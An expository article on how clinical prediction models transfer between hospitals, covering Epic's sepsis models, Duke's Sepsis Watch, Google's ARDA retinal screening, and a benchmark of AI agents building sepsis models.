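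After fine-tuning, most of the models scored close to 0.9 on the index, and their embeddings separated types of tissue about as well as before. This is the most encouraging result so far for existing models. With most scores so close, the index is less useful for choosing between models, and a hospital would still need to check the errors on its own slides.

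## The Epic sepsis model across American hospitals

Sepsis models learn from a hospital's written records, which reflect its habits just as its scans do. In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) that about 1.7 million American adults are hospitalized with sepsis each year, and they cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But doctors can often be sure of the diagnosis only in hindsight, as the physician Karandeep Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021).

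Epic Systems sells health-record software, which 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018 it released a sepsis model as part of that software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which adds up a patient's measurements with a weight on each:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+b_kx_k$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability of sepsis, and the $x$ values include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. Training penalizes large weights $b$ so that the formula relies less on chance patterns. Epic trained the model on 405,000 patient encounters (hospital visits or stays) from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Every hospital then received the same weights. The software calculated a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes, and Epic recommended an alert threshold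 between 5 and 8.

### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital, which had supplied none of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's AUROC was 0.63.

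At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients it flagged. The other 183 got antibiotics late or not at all, and they made up about one in every 38 flagged stays.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team trying to catch as many possible cases as it can. The company told Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021), that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold and that each hospital has to find its own balance. It also pointed out that the model could have helped those 183 patients.

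Michigan's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than two-thirds of sepsis cases. It could not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, objected that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, even though clinicians are known to miss cases. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong given its definition of sepsis.

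### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

A model that takes antibiotic orders as an input can score well by picking out patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. The model can use the order as a shortcut, just as a model that reads X-rays can use the metal marker on the image.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered at Michigan. The researchers calculated the first model's results on 77,582 hospital stays three times, each time excluding more of the later scores. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate (a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis).

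| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last restriction, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing. This restriction affects most cases, because clinicians had begun treatment or testing before the patient met the formal criteria in 85% of the stays with sepsis. Part of the fall could reflect how little data a model has early in a stay. But the result also depended heavily on which clinical order set the cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.53 for scores from before the first blood culture and 0.61 for scores from before the first fluids.

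Another group compared Epic's model with older bedside checklists and found that the model often flagged sepsis later than the checklists did. It seemed to predict sepsis long after the clinician had acted, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Leakage also makes a model hard to transfer between hospitals, because some order tests such as lactate more readily than others, and a model with fixed weights counts an order the same way at each one.

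Differences in patient mix also help explain why the first model's performance varied between hospitals. A 2023 study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other health problems of very sick patients.

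The measurements that distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it also vary between departments of a single hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) found that 95.1% of the clinical measurements tested differed between the two groups in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Lactate was the only measurement that differed in all nine departments. Some of the gap between departments may come from differences in the number of patients, since real differences are harder to detect in small groups.

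### A second version, adjusted at each hospital

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, in which each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patient that ends in a number. The model's output comes from adding up the numbers:

$$F(x)=f_1(x)+f_2(x)+\dots+f_M(x)$$

Training builds the trees one after another, and each new tree $f_m$ corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Unlike the first model's weighted sum, trees can easily learn that a fast heartbeat is a stronger sign of sepsis when blood pressure is low.

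Epic also changed the label to Sepsis-3, the definition based on organ failure, and let each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past patients. At Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern United States, Epic set the model's structure and inputs, and local staff trained it on about 250,000 encounters.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, according to Epic figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The study is the largest test of the new model so far, covering 227,091 encounters in four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had fine-tuned the model. To compare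 them fairly, the researchers found the score threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate among encounters analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
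| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version ran silently on the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and its PPV at 60% sensitivity was between 7% and 14%. The new model performed better at every site and every threshold. This is a much better comparison than one between the new results and the AUROC of 0.63 from 2021, which was based on different patients and a different definition of sepsis.

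The new model also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that dropping the scores that followed orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but dropping those that followed the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75.

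The table's 60% sensitivity for Michigan leaves out 30% of the sepsis cases there. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who developed sepsis during that time. Counting them as missed cases lowers the sensitivity to about 42%, though an alert would have had little time to help people who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving.

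### Why a borrowed threshold misfires

The row of thresholds in the table is the most useful result for a hospital about to switch the model on. Let $S$ be a patient's highest score before sepsis begins. The threshold $t$ for 60% sensitivity is the score that 60% of patients with sepsis reach:

$$P(S\geq t\mid\text{sepsis})=0.60$$

At Michigan $t$ was 14 and at Emory it was 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, its sensitivity would have been:

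$$P_{\text{Michigan}}(S\geq 37\mid\text{sepsis})=0.60-P_{\text{Michigan}}(14\leq S<37\mid\text{sepsis})$$

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed every patient with sepsis whose score peaked between 14 and 37, on top of the 40% it was already missing. The system would have seemed to be working normally, because the main sign of the problem would have been fewer alerts. If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more cases, but it would also have raised a false alarm for every patient without sepsis whose score peaked in that range.

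Raising the alert threshold can make a larger share of alerts correct, but the model may then miss many more cases. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11%, while a higher threshold caught 60% with a PPV of 20%.

The numbers differ because the score is not a probability and fine-tuning gives each hospital a slightly different model with its own scale. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Length of stay probably matters too. The typical patient received 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth, and a patient who is scored more often is more likely to cross any given threshold by chance.

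Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25. This would have caught more than 60% of sepsis cases at three of the four hospital systems that Wong and colleagues studied, but less than 60% at the fourth, Michigan. Hospitals can avoid this variation by agreeing on a target, such as a sensitivity or a number of alerts that staff can handle, and then finding the score that meets it on their own patients.

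Wong and colleagues could not test the second version without fine-tuning, so their study does not show whether fine-tuning explains its better results. In the June 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the unadjusted model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, covering 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.86, well within the range of the fine-tuned models. At a threshold of 25, it had a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%. The unadjusted model can therefore do respectably at a new site, but how much fine-tuning adds is still unclear because none of these studies ran both forms of the model on the same patients.

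### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these results use only each patient's highest score. On a ward, however, the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and each one may trigger an alert to nurses.

The results look worse when each score is counted separately. At the thresholds in the table, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours, and 24 to 69 for each one followed by sepsis within four hours. Silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the total, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate.

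Tuttle and colleagues found a wider gap. In their hospitals, the AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient but 0.62 when calculated per prediction. The PPV fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the usual per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it takes the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores false alarms earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis tend to go home quickly (half of them within five hours), so they have little time to trigger a false alarm.

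Their AUROC of 0.62 may in turn understate the model's performance. They calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, which gave the model no credit for predicting that patients are at higher risk soon after they arrive. Wong and colleagues reported 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction over 12 hours. Both methods are defensible, but for planning nurses' workload, the number of alerts matters more than either AUROC.

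Silencing alerts lowered Tuttle's AUROC further, to 0.53. Patients who later developed sepsis often set off an alert too early, and further alerts were then silenced during the hours when a warning would have been useful.

Even an accurate model may not save lives. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study suggesting that patients do better with an Epic sepsis model. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. But the researchers identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff looking for sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

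### One model, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues ran the fine-tuned model silently on 198,494 encounters and evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and organ failure. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, requires signs of inflammation and organ failure. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed to track national trends, requires organ failure and sustained antibiotic treatment.

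| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Changing the definition shifted the AUROC by 0.09 for the same model and patients. This is nearly as large as the 0.10 difference between the highest and lowest AUROCs at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues compared. AUROCs from studies with different definitions are therefore little help in judging which model is better.

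The model had its highest AUROC under the SEP-1 definition, meaning that it was best at ranking SEP-1 cases above other patients. But there were fewer than half as many SEP-1 cases as Sepsis-3 cases, so its PPV was lower under SEP-1 than under Sepsis-3, with a larger share of false alerts.

The choice of patients matters as much as the definition. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Only 0.3% of those visits involved sepsis, compared with 10% among patients admitted from the emergency department. A model can get a high AUROC across both groups largely by separating patients ill enough to be admitted from the rest, much as the pneumonia network in the chest X-ray study gained from identifying the hospital. When the analysis was limited to admitted patients, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The mix of patients probably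 also explains part of the pattern across the four health systems, since MetroHealth and Emory had many more short visits than Michigan and OHSU.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Duke University in North Carolina built its own sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, and has used it since November 2018. It is a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's measurements in order and carries a running summary from one hour to the next. Duke trained it on records from October 2014 to December 2015.

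Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke's Sepsis Watch model at four emergency departments run by Summa Health in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. On Duke's own patients it had been 0.882 in the first test and 0.943 in a later period, so the model performed about as well at the new sites. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, adds that with thresholds set for 60% sensitivity at each site, the PPV was between 16% and 24%.

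This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work in another state, at community hospitals and without fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that Sepsis Watch transfers to new hospitals better than Epic's model. All the patients started in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to spot, and the researchers looked only at the first 36 hours. The second version of Epic's model scored 0.90 and 0.92 at the two health systems with the most emergency cases. The four Ohio sites also belong to one organisation, and several of the researchers work at Duke. None of these studies compared the two models directly by running both on the same patients.

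### Sepsis models built by AI agents

AI agents can now build a prediction model from start to finish, choosing the method and writing the code. *Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, October 2026) tested four such agents on 15 medical prediction tasks. In one task, the agents received records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital system and had to predict sepsis in 4,000 patients from another. The scoring rewarded timely alarms and penalised false and missed ones.

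The agents' models kept only 41% to 63% of the score they reached when the training data covered both systems. A simple boosted-tree model built for comparison kept 52%. Models for predicting death in intensive care kept at least 99% of their score at new hospitals.

A likely reason is that hospitals record deaths in the same way, while a sepsis label depends on what doctors order. But the death models were also trained on data from over 200 hospitals, and the sepsis models on data from one hospital system. The sepsis comparison is also a little uneven, because the easier test included patients from both systems and the harder one included only patients from the second.

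In another task, the agents also received labelled records from 500 patients at the new hospital. With these records, the simple model improved from 52% to 65% and Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, improved from 52% to 67%, but another agent's average score fell slightly. A few hundred local patients, perhaps a few dozen of them with sepsis, may be too few to repair a model reliably. Mass General Brigham, by comparison, had used 250,000 encounters.

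The researchers checked 13 of the agents' sepsis submissions for use of future information and found that three had used later hours of a patient's record to make earlier predictions. Across all 15 tasks, the two best agents had about three times the calibration error of the simple models, mostly because some of their models output patients' ranks instead of probabilities. When the instructions for a hospital readmission task asked for good calibration as well as a high AUROC, the average calibration error fell from 0.172 to 0.016 and the AUROC stayed about the same.

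### One test elsewhere or many at home

After the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant stressed the importance of external validation in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (2021). Others, including Van Calster and three colleagues in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), doubt that a hospital can learn what it needs to know from a test done elsewhere. On this view, a hospital should test a model on its own patients and keep testing it. Wong and colleagues recommend local validation to any health system that wants to use the second version of Epic's model.

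The thresholds of 14 and 37 are a strong argument for local testing. A fifth hospital could not have learned which score to use from four careful external validations. Fine-tuning strengthens the argument because it gives a hospital a version of the model that nobody else has tested.

The difficulty is that local tests need staff and a lot of patients. To estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence, a hospital needs this many patients with sepsis:

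$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times0.6\times0.4}{0.05^2}\approx 369$$

Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together had 102 cases in five and a half months, so they would need about 20 months to collect enough. By then the patients or the software may have changed. Valan and colleagues value a model that works without local fine-tuning partly because fine-tuning takes expertise, personnel and computing equipment.

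Local tests can also easily overstate a model's performance. A hospital that tested Epic's first model on scores from the whole stay, as in the top row of Kamran's table, would have found an AUROC of 0.87. The problem emerged only when independent researchers used a stricter method, and their finding was useful to hospitals that could never have run such a study.

The two kinds of test therefore suit different decisions. External validation was the right way to find out that the first model ranked patients poorly, which no choice of threshold could have fixed. If a model passes external validation, a hospital still needs its own data to set the threshold and find out how many alerts staff will get.

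### Watching for drift

Even a well-chosen threshold can become outdated. When COVID-19 reached American hospitals in spring 2020, nurses at Michigan complained of too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted alerts from Epic's first model in four health systems, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day.

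The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Cancelled operations can explain some of that rise, since they left the hospitals with fewer and sicker patients. But the number of alerts also grew, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct. They note that even correct alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of resources. They also warn that many hospitals had designed their response to alerts with bacterial sepsis in mind, so it might not suit patients with COVID-19.

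Counting alerts is the easiest way to monitor a model because it requires no diagnoses. A hospital can notice a jump within days, but it can't tell from the count whether the model or the patients have changed. Measuring accuracy takes longer because someone has to establish who had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC for each week from March to August 2024 and found no drift, but less than six months without a new epidemic is a fairly weak test.

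Once alerts are live, they also affect the data used to judge them. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection if doctors take a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may prompt them to do both, which makes a false alarm look more like a correct one. But if early treatment prevents sepsis, a useful alert can look false. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an account of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that such feedback loops complicate retraining, since the new training data would include the effects of the old alerts.

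Dutta's and Tuttle's teams avoided this by testing a model that was running silently, so clinicians never saw its scores. Silent testing is harder once the alerts are in use. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both of Epic's versions silently side by side, but their hospitals already depended on the alerts to care for patients. The team instead checked whether sepsis rates had changed after the switch to the new model, and found no change.

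## Google's diabetic eye screening in Thailand and India

Screening for diabetic eye disease depends less on doctors' habits than sepsis prediction does, because the signs of disease are visible in a photograph. Google's screening system, Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA), has detected the disease well in several countries. Most of its problems in practice have come from photographs it could not read.

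In diabetic retinopathy, damaged blood vessels in the retina leak or become blocked. Fragile new vessels grow in the most advanced form, called proliferative retinopathy. About half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). Laser treatment and injections make blindness much less likely, but patients may notice nothing until the disease is advanced, so health services try to screen everyone with diabetes.

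A nurse or technician photographs the retina through the pupil, and a grader rates the image on a five-point scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Graders also check for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show the swelling, so they look for fatty deposits near the centre. Patients with macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy should see an eye doctor, and graders call their disease referable.

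ARDA grades retinal images by combining the outputs of ten neural networks. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* that it gives a confidence between 0 and 1 for each grade and for macular oedema, then uses a series of thresholds to convert these numbers into a single grade. It also checks whether the image is good enough to grade. Google trained the system on more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, an American collection, and from Indian hospitals. In a 2016 test at its more sensitive setting, it detected 97.5% of referable cases in American images and 96.1% in French ones, with a specificity of over 93% in both.

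### Thailand's archived photographs

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. Its national programme aimed to screen at least 60% of patients with diabetes in each region, but it reached fewer than half each year, partly because it lacked trained graders.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran ARDA on old retinal photographs from 7,517 patients across Thailand's 13 health regions. They compared it with 13 people who graded images for the programme, one per region, some ophthalmologists and others nurses or technicians. ARDA caught 97% of the images with at least moderate retinopathy. The graders together caught 74%, with individual graders ranging from 41% to 91%. The graders had slightly higher specificity, 98% against 96%.

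These figures somewhat overstate how well both ARDA and the graders performed. When ARDA and the grader agreed on an image, the researchers usually accepted the shared answer as correct, so a case that both had missed counted as healthy. Retina specialists checked a random 5% of the agreed images and disagreed with about 4% of the answers. Extrapolating from that sample lowers ARDA's sensitivity to 86% and the graders' to 61%. ARDA still found far more cases than the graders, even though none of its training images came from that country.

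The comparison also left out 4,595 of the 29,943 images (15%) because ARDA or the grader had judged them unreadable, though a clinic would still have to decide what to do with those patients. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusion may have inflated ARDA's results.

### Eleven clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied the use of ARDA in eleven Thai clinics. Over eight months, they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed the nurses about the work.

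Before ARDA, nurses emailed photographs to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, and typically got the results one or two weeks later. ARDA could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Some of the nurses Beede and colleagues interviewed hoped to improve their own grading by comparing it with the system's, and others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their readings.

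When the system worked, it sped up screening. But it rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Without eye drops, a pupil opens wide only in a dark room, and a narrow pupil lets too little light reach the retina. The system might then reject the picture for blur or dark areas that could hide signs of disease.

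Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was a burden for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated by rejections when they thought the eye looked healthy, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing the picture. But ARDA may not have been too strict. In the archive study, specialists reviewed a sample of images that ARDA and the regional graders disagreed about, and agreed with ARDA on readability 71% of the time.

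Slow internet connections caused further delays because the clinics had to upload every image to the remote computers that ran ARDA. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some patients had to come back for another appointment.

The team then changed the rules so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The fix required no change to the model, but it used specialists' time, which was scarce in Thailand.

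### Testing ARDA on patients as they arrived

Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok funded a larger study of ARDA in use, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) presents results from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. ARDA gave its recommendation immediately, and a regional retina specialist also read every image as a safety measure.

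For disease that threatens vision (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema), ARDA had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, compared with 84.8% and 95.5% for the specialists. These results are stronger evidence than the archive test, because nurses took the photographs under working conditions and ARDA's results were used in patients' care.

The clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, including those with poor eyesight or unreadable images as well as those with retinopathy. Retinal Physician's review *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reports that rejection rates in the study ranged from 8% to 39%. The study also excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph at all, so it probably understates how often screening fails to produce a result.

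### An audit after 600,000 screenings

In India, Google and its partner Verily introduced ARDA with Aravind Eye Hospitals, a large group based in Tamil Nadu. An early prospective test at two Indian sites found sensitivities of 88.9% and 92.1% for at least moderate retinopathy. *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) reports that ARDA had provided over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026.

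Brant and colleagues audited the Indian service after about 600,000 screenings. They drew images at random from those that ARDA had processed, roughly once a quarter between January 2019 and July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 graded each image without relying on ARDA's answer. The final sample had 4,537 images, each from a different patient, from 45 sites that included rural centres and city hospitals.

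ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4% for severe or proliferative retinopathy. Only 3.7% of the readable images showed disease this advanced, so about half of ARDA's severe grades were false positives (a positive predictive value of 50.7%). It graded four severe cases as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. Brant and colleagues therefore reported that ARDA failed to refer 0% of severe cases, or 3.7% with macular oedema included.

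One limitation of the audit is that it counted only images on which all three graders agreed. This probably raised the scores, since images that divide experts are likely to be harder for software too. Another is that the graders had to judge macular oedema from flat photographs, without the cross-sectional scans that show it best. Many of the authors also worked for Google or Verily, so an independent audit would be useful, although they did publish the rejection rates, the least flattering part of the results.

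ARDA rejected 947 of the images, or 20.9%, as too poor to grade for retinopathy. The ophthalmologists rejected 596, or 13.1%, so they could read at least 351 images that ARDA could not. ARDA's rejection rate was 32.5% among patients over 60 and 14.9% among younger patients. Brant and colleagues suspect the difference was due to pupils that did not open fully and clouding of the eye, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to check this.

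### What the sensitivity leaves out

Brant and colleagues calculated sensitivity only from readable images, so a patient whose picture ARDA rejects cannot lower it. To see how much this could matter, let $r$ be the share of severely ill patients whose images ARDA rejects, $s$ the share of the others whom it refers, and $a$ the share of rejected patients who turn up for a further examination. If everyone whom ARDA refers for visible disease goes to the appointment, then:

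$$\text{share of severely ill patients examined}=(1-r)\,s+r\,a$$

In the audit, $s$ was 1 for severe disease. If ARDA rejects severely ill patients as often as everyone else, $r$ is 0.209. If half of those rejected turn up, the service examines about 90% of severely ill patients, or 84% if ARDA rejects them at the rate for people over 60. The published sensitivity would be 97.0% in either case.

The assumption that half of them attend may even be too optimistic. In a randomised trial cited by Retinal Physician, every young person offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider in the usual way. Attendance could be quite different in Tamil Nadu, where the patients are mostly older, but a referral does not guarantee an examination. Brant and colleagues' estimate that ARDA has led to at least 22,200 referrals of people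 with severe disease needs the same caution, because it does not count how many of them were treated.

Rejection also sends healthy people to specialists. ARDA rejected more of the sampled images (947) than it marked as showing referable disease (at most 906). Staff took up to three photographs of each eye, and if none was readable, they used drops to widen the pupil and tried again. Some rejections therefore didn't lead to a trip, and the share of patients who left without a result was probably lower than 20.9%.

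A developer can raise a system's measured accuracy by having it reject more images. Google set ARDA's quality threshold high so that the part that grades disease would receive clearer images. Brant and colleagues say that a hospital could in principle adjust the threshold. Lowering it would give more patients a result the same day, but ARDA would have to grade harder images, and its measured accuracy would probably fall. To compare two products, a hospital needs each one's rejection rate and sensitivity, both broken down by age group.

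### Cameras and pupils

The clinic's camera also affects how many images are readable. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues (2022) used the Thai programme's photographs to compare cameras that work without eye drops. Of 19,408 images, 20.9% were unreadable. Patients with unreadable images were 66 years old on average, compared with 58 for the others. The table gives the percentage of each camera's images that were unreadable, calculated from the study's counts, and ARDA's sensitivity on the readable images.

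| Camera | Megapixels | Unreadable images | Sensitivity on readable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowa Nonmyd | 2 | 43% | 93.5% |
| Kowa Nonmyd α-DIII | 8 | 19% | 96.6% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 10 | 15% | 97.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd WX | 12 | 6% | 89.7% |
| Kowa VX 10 α | 12.3 | 14% | 98.7% |
| Kowa VX 20 | 15 | 12% | 91.9% |
| Kowa Nonmyd 7 | 16 | 28% | 94.6% |
| Nidek AFC 210 | 18 | 22% | 98.4% |

Sensitivity varied by 9 percentage points across the cameras, and the share of unreadable images varied by 37. The oldest-style camera, with 2 megapixels, had by far the largest share of unreadable images, but more pixels did not reliably help. A clinic using that camera could report a sensitivity of 93.5% while getting no usable picture in more than 40% of cases. Each camera photographed different patients at different clinics, so some of the variation may come from the patients, the lighting or the staff.

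Handheld cameras are a harder test. They are cheap and portable, and health workers in poorer countries often use them without pupil-widening drops because official policies restrict who may give the drops. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, Nunez do Rio, Nderitu and colleagues (2022) tested a competing product, which the Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed on images taken through widened pupils. Field workers went house to house in 20 parts of India and photographed 11,199 people with a handheld camera, without drops.

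The software identified 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, and 29.6% of the eyes it called referable actually had it. Human graders found more than 30% of the images unreadable at some sites. Patients with unreadable images also needed to go to hospital, and when the researchers counted them together with the referable cases, the software's sensitivity was 72.1%.

This drop is much larger than any in ARDA's studies, as one would expect when both the pupils and the camera differ from those in the training data. However, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the pupils from that of the camera or the field workers' limited training. The comparison also put the software at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it graded only photographs centred on the macula, while the human graders could also see others. Nunez do Rio and colleagues call their result a worst case and recommend training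 such systems on the kind of images they will have to grade in the community.

### Independent tests of competing products

Google staff took part in most of the research on ARDA, and the best independent evidence is about other products. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 suppliers, including Google and Verily, to a test on the English national programme's patients in north-east London. Eight took part, but Google and Verily did not. The researchers had no commercial interest in any of the products, and the suppliers never saw the human grades.

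The test covered 201,438 screening visits by patients who were 32% White, 39% South Asian and 17% Black. All eight products caught at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, with little variation between ethnic groups. The products differed much more from one another on milder disease and healthy eyes. The table shows four of the products.

| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | Same, with unreadable images counted | Same, patients aged 75 and over | False alarms, no retinopathy |
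|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 26.4% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 70.0% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 59.1% | 4.3% |

The second and third columns of percentages show the opposite fault to ARDA's. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a product as successful when it flagged an image that the human graders had found unreadable, whatever the reason. The scores fell because the products sometimes passed such images as free of disease. MONA gave the fewest false alarms, but it flagged only 59% of patients aged 75 and over who had referable disease or unreadable images. A product that rejects too few images can wrongly reassure an older patient with a cataract, who would then have no reason to go back.

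False alarms are also less harmful when the software is used to sort images, as Rudnicka and colleagues propose. A human grader would check any positive result or rejection, and the patient would have to travel only if the grader agreed. On their figures, this could remove between 26% and 77% of visits from the graders' queue, depending on the product. England can do this because it already has trained graders and staff who widen the pupils of everyone they screen, both of which a clinic in rural Thailand would lack.

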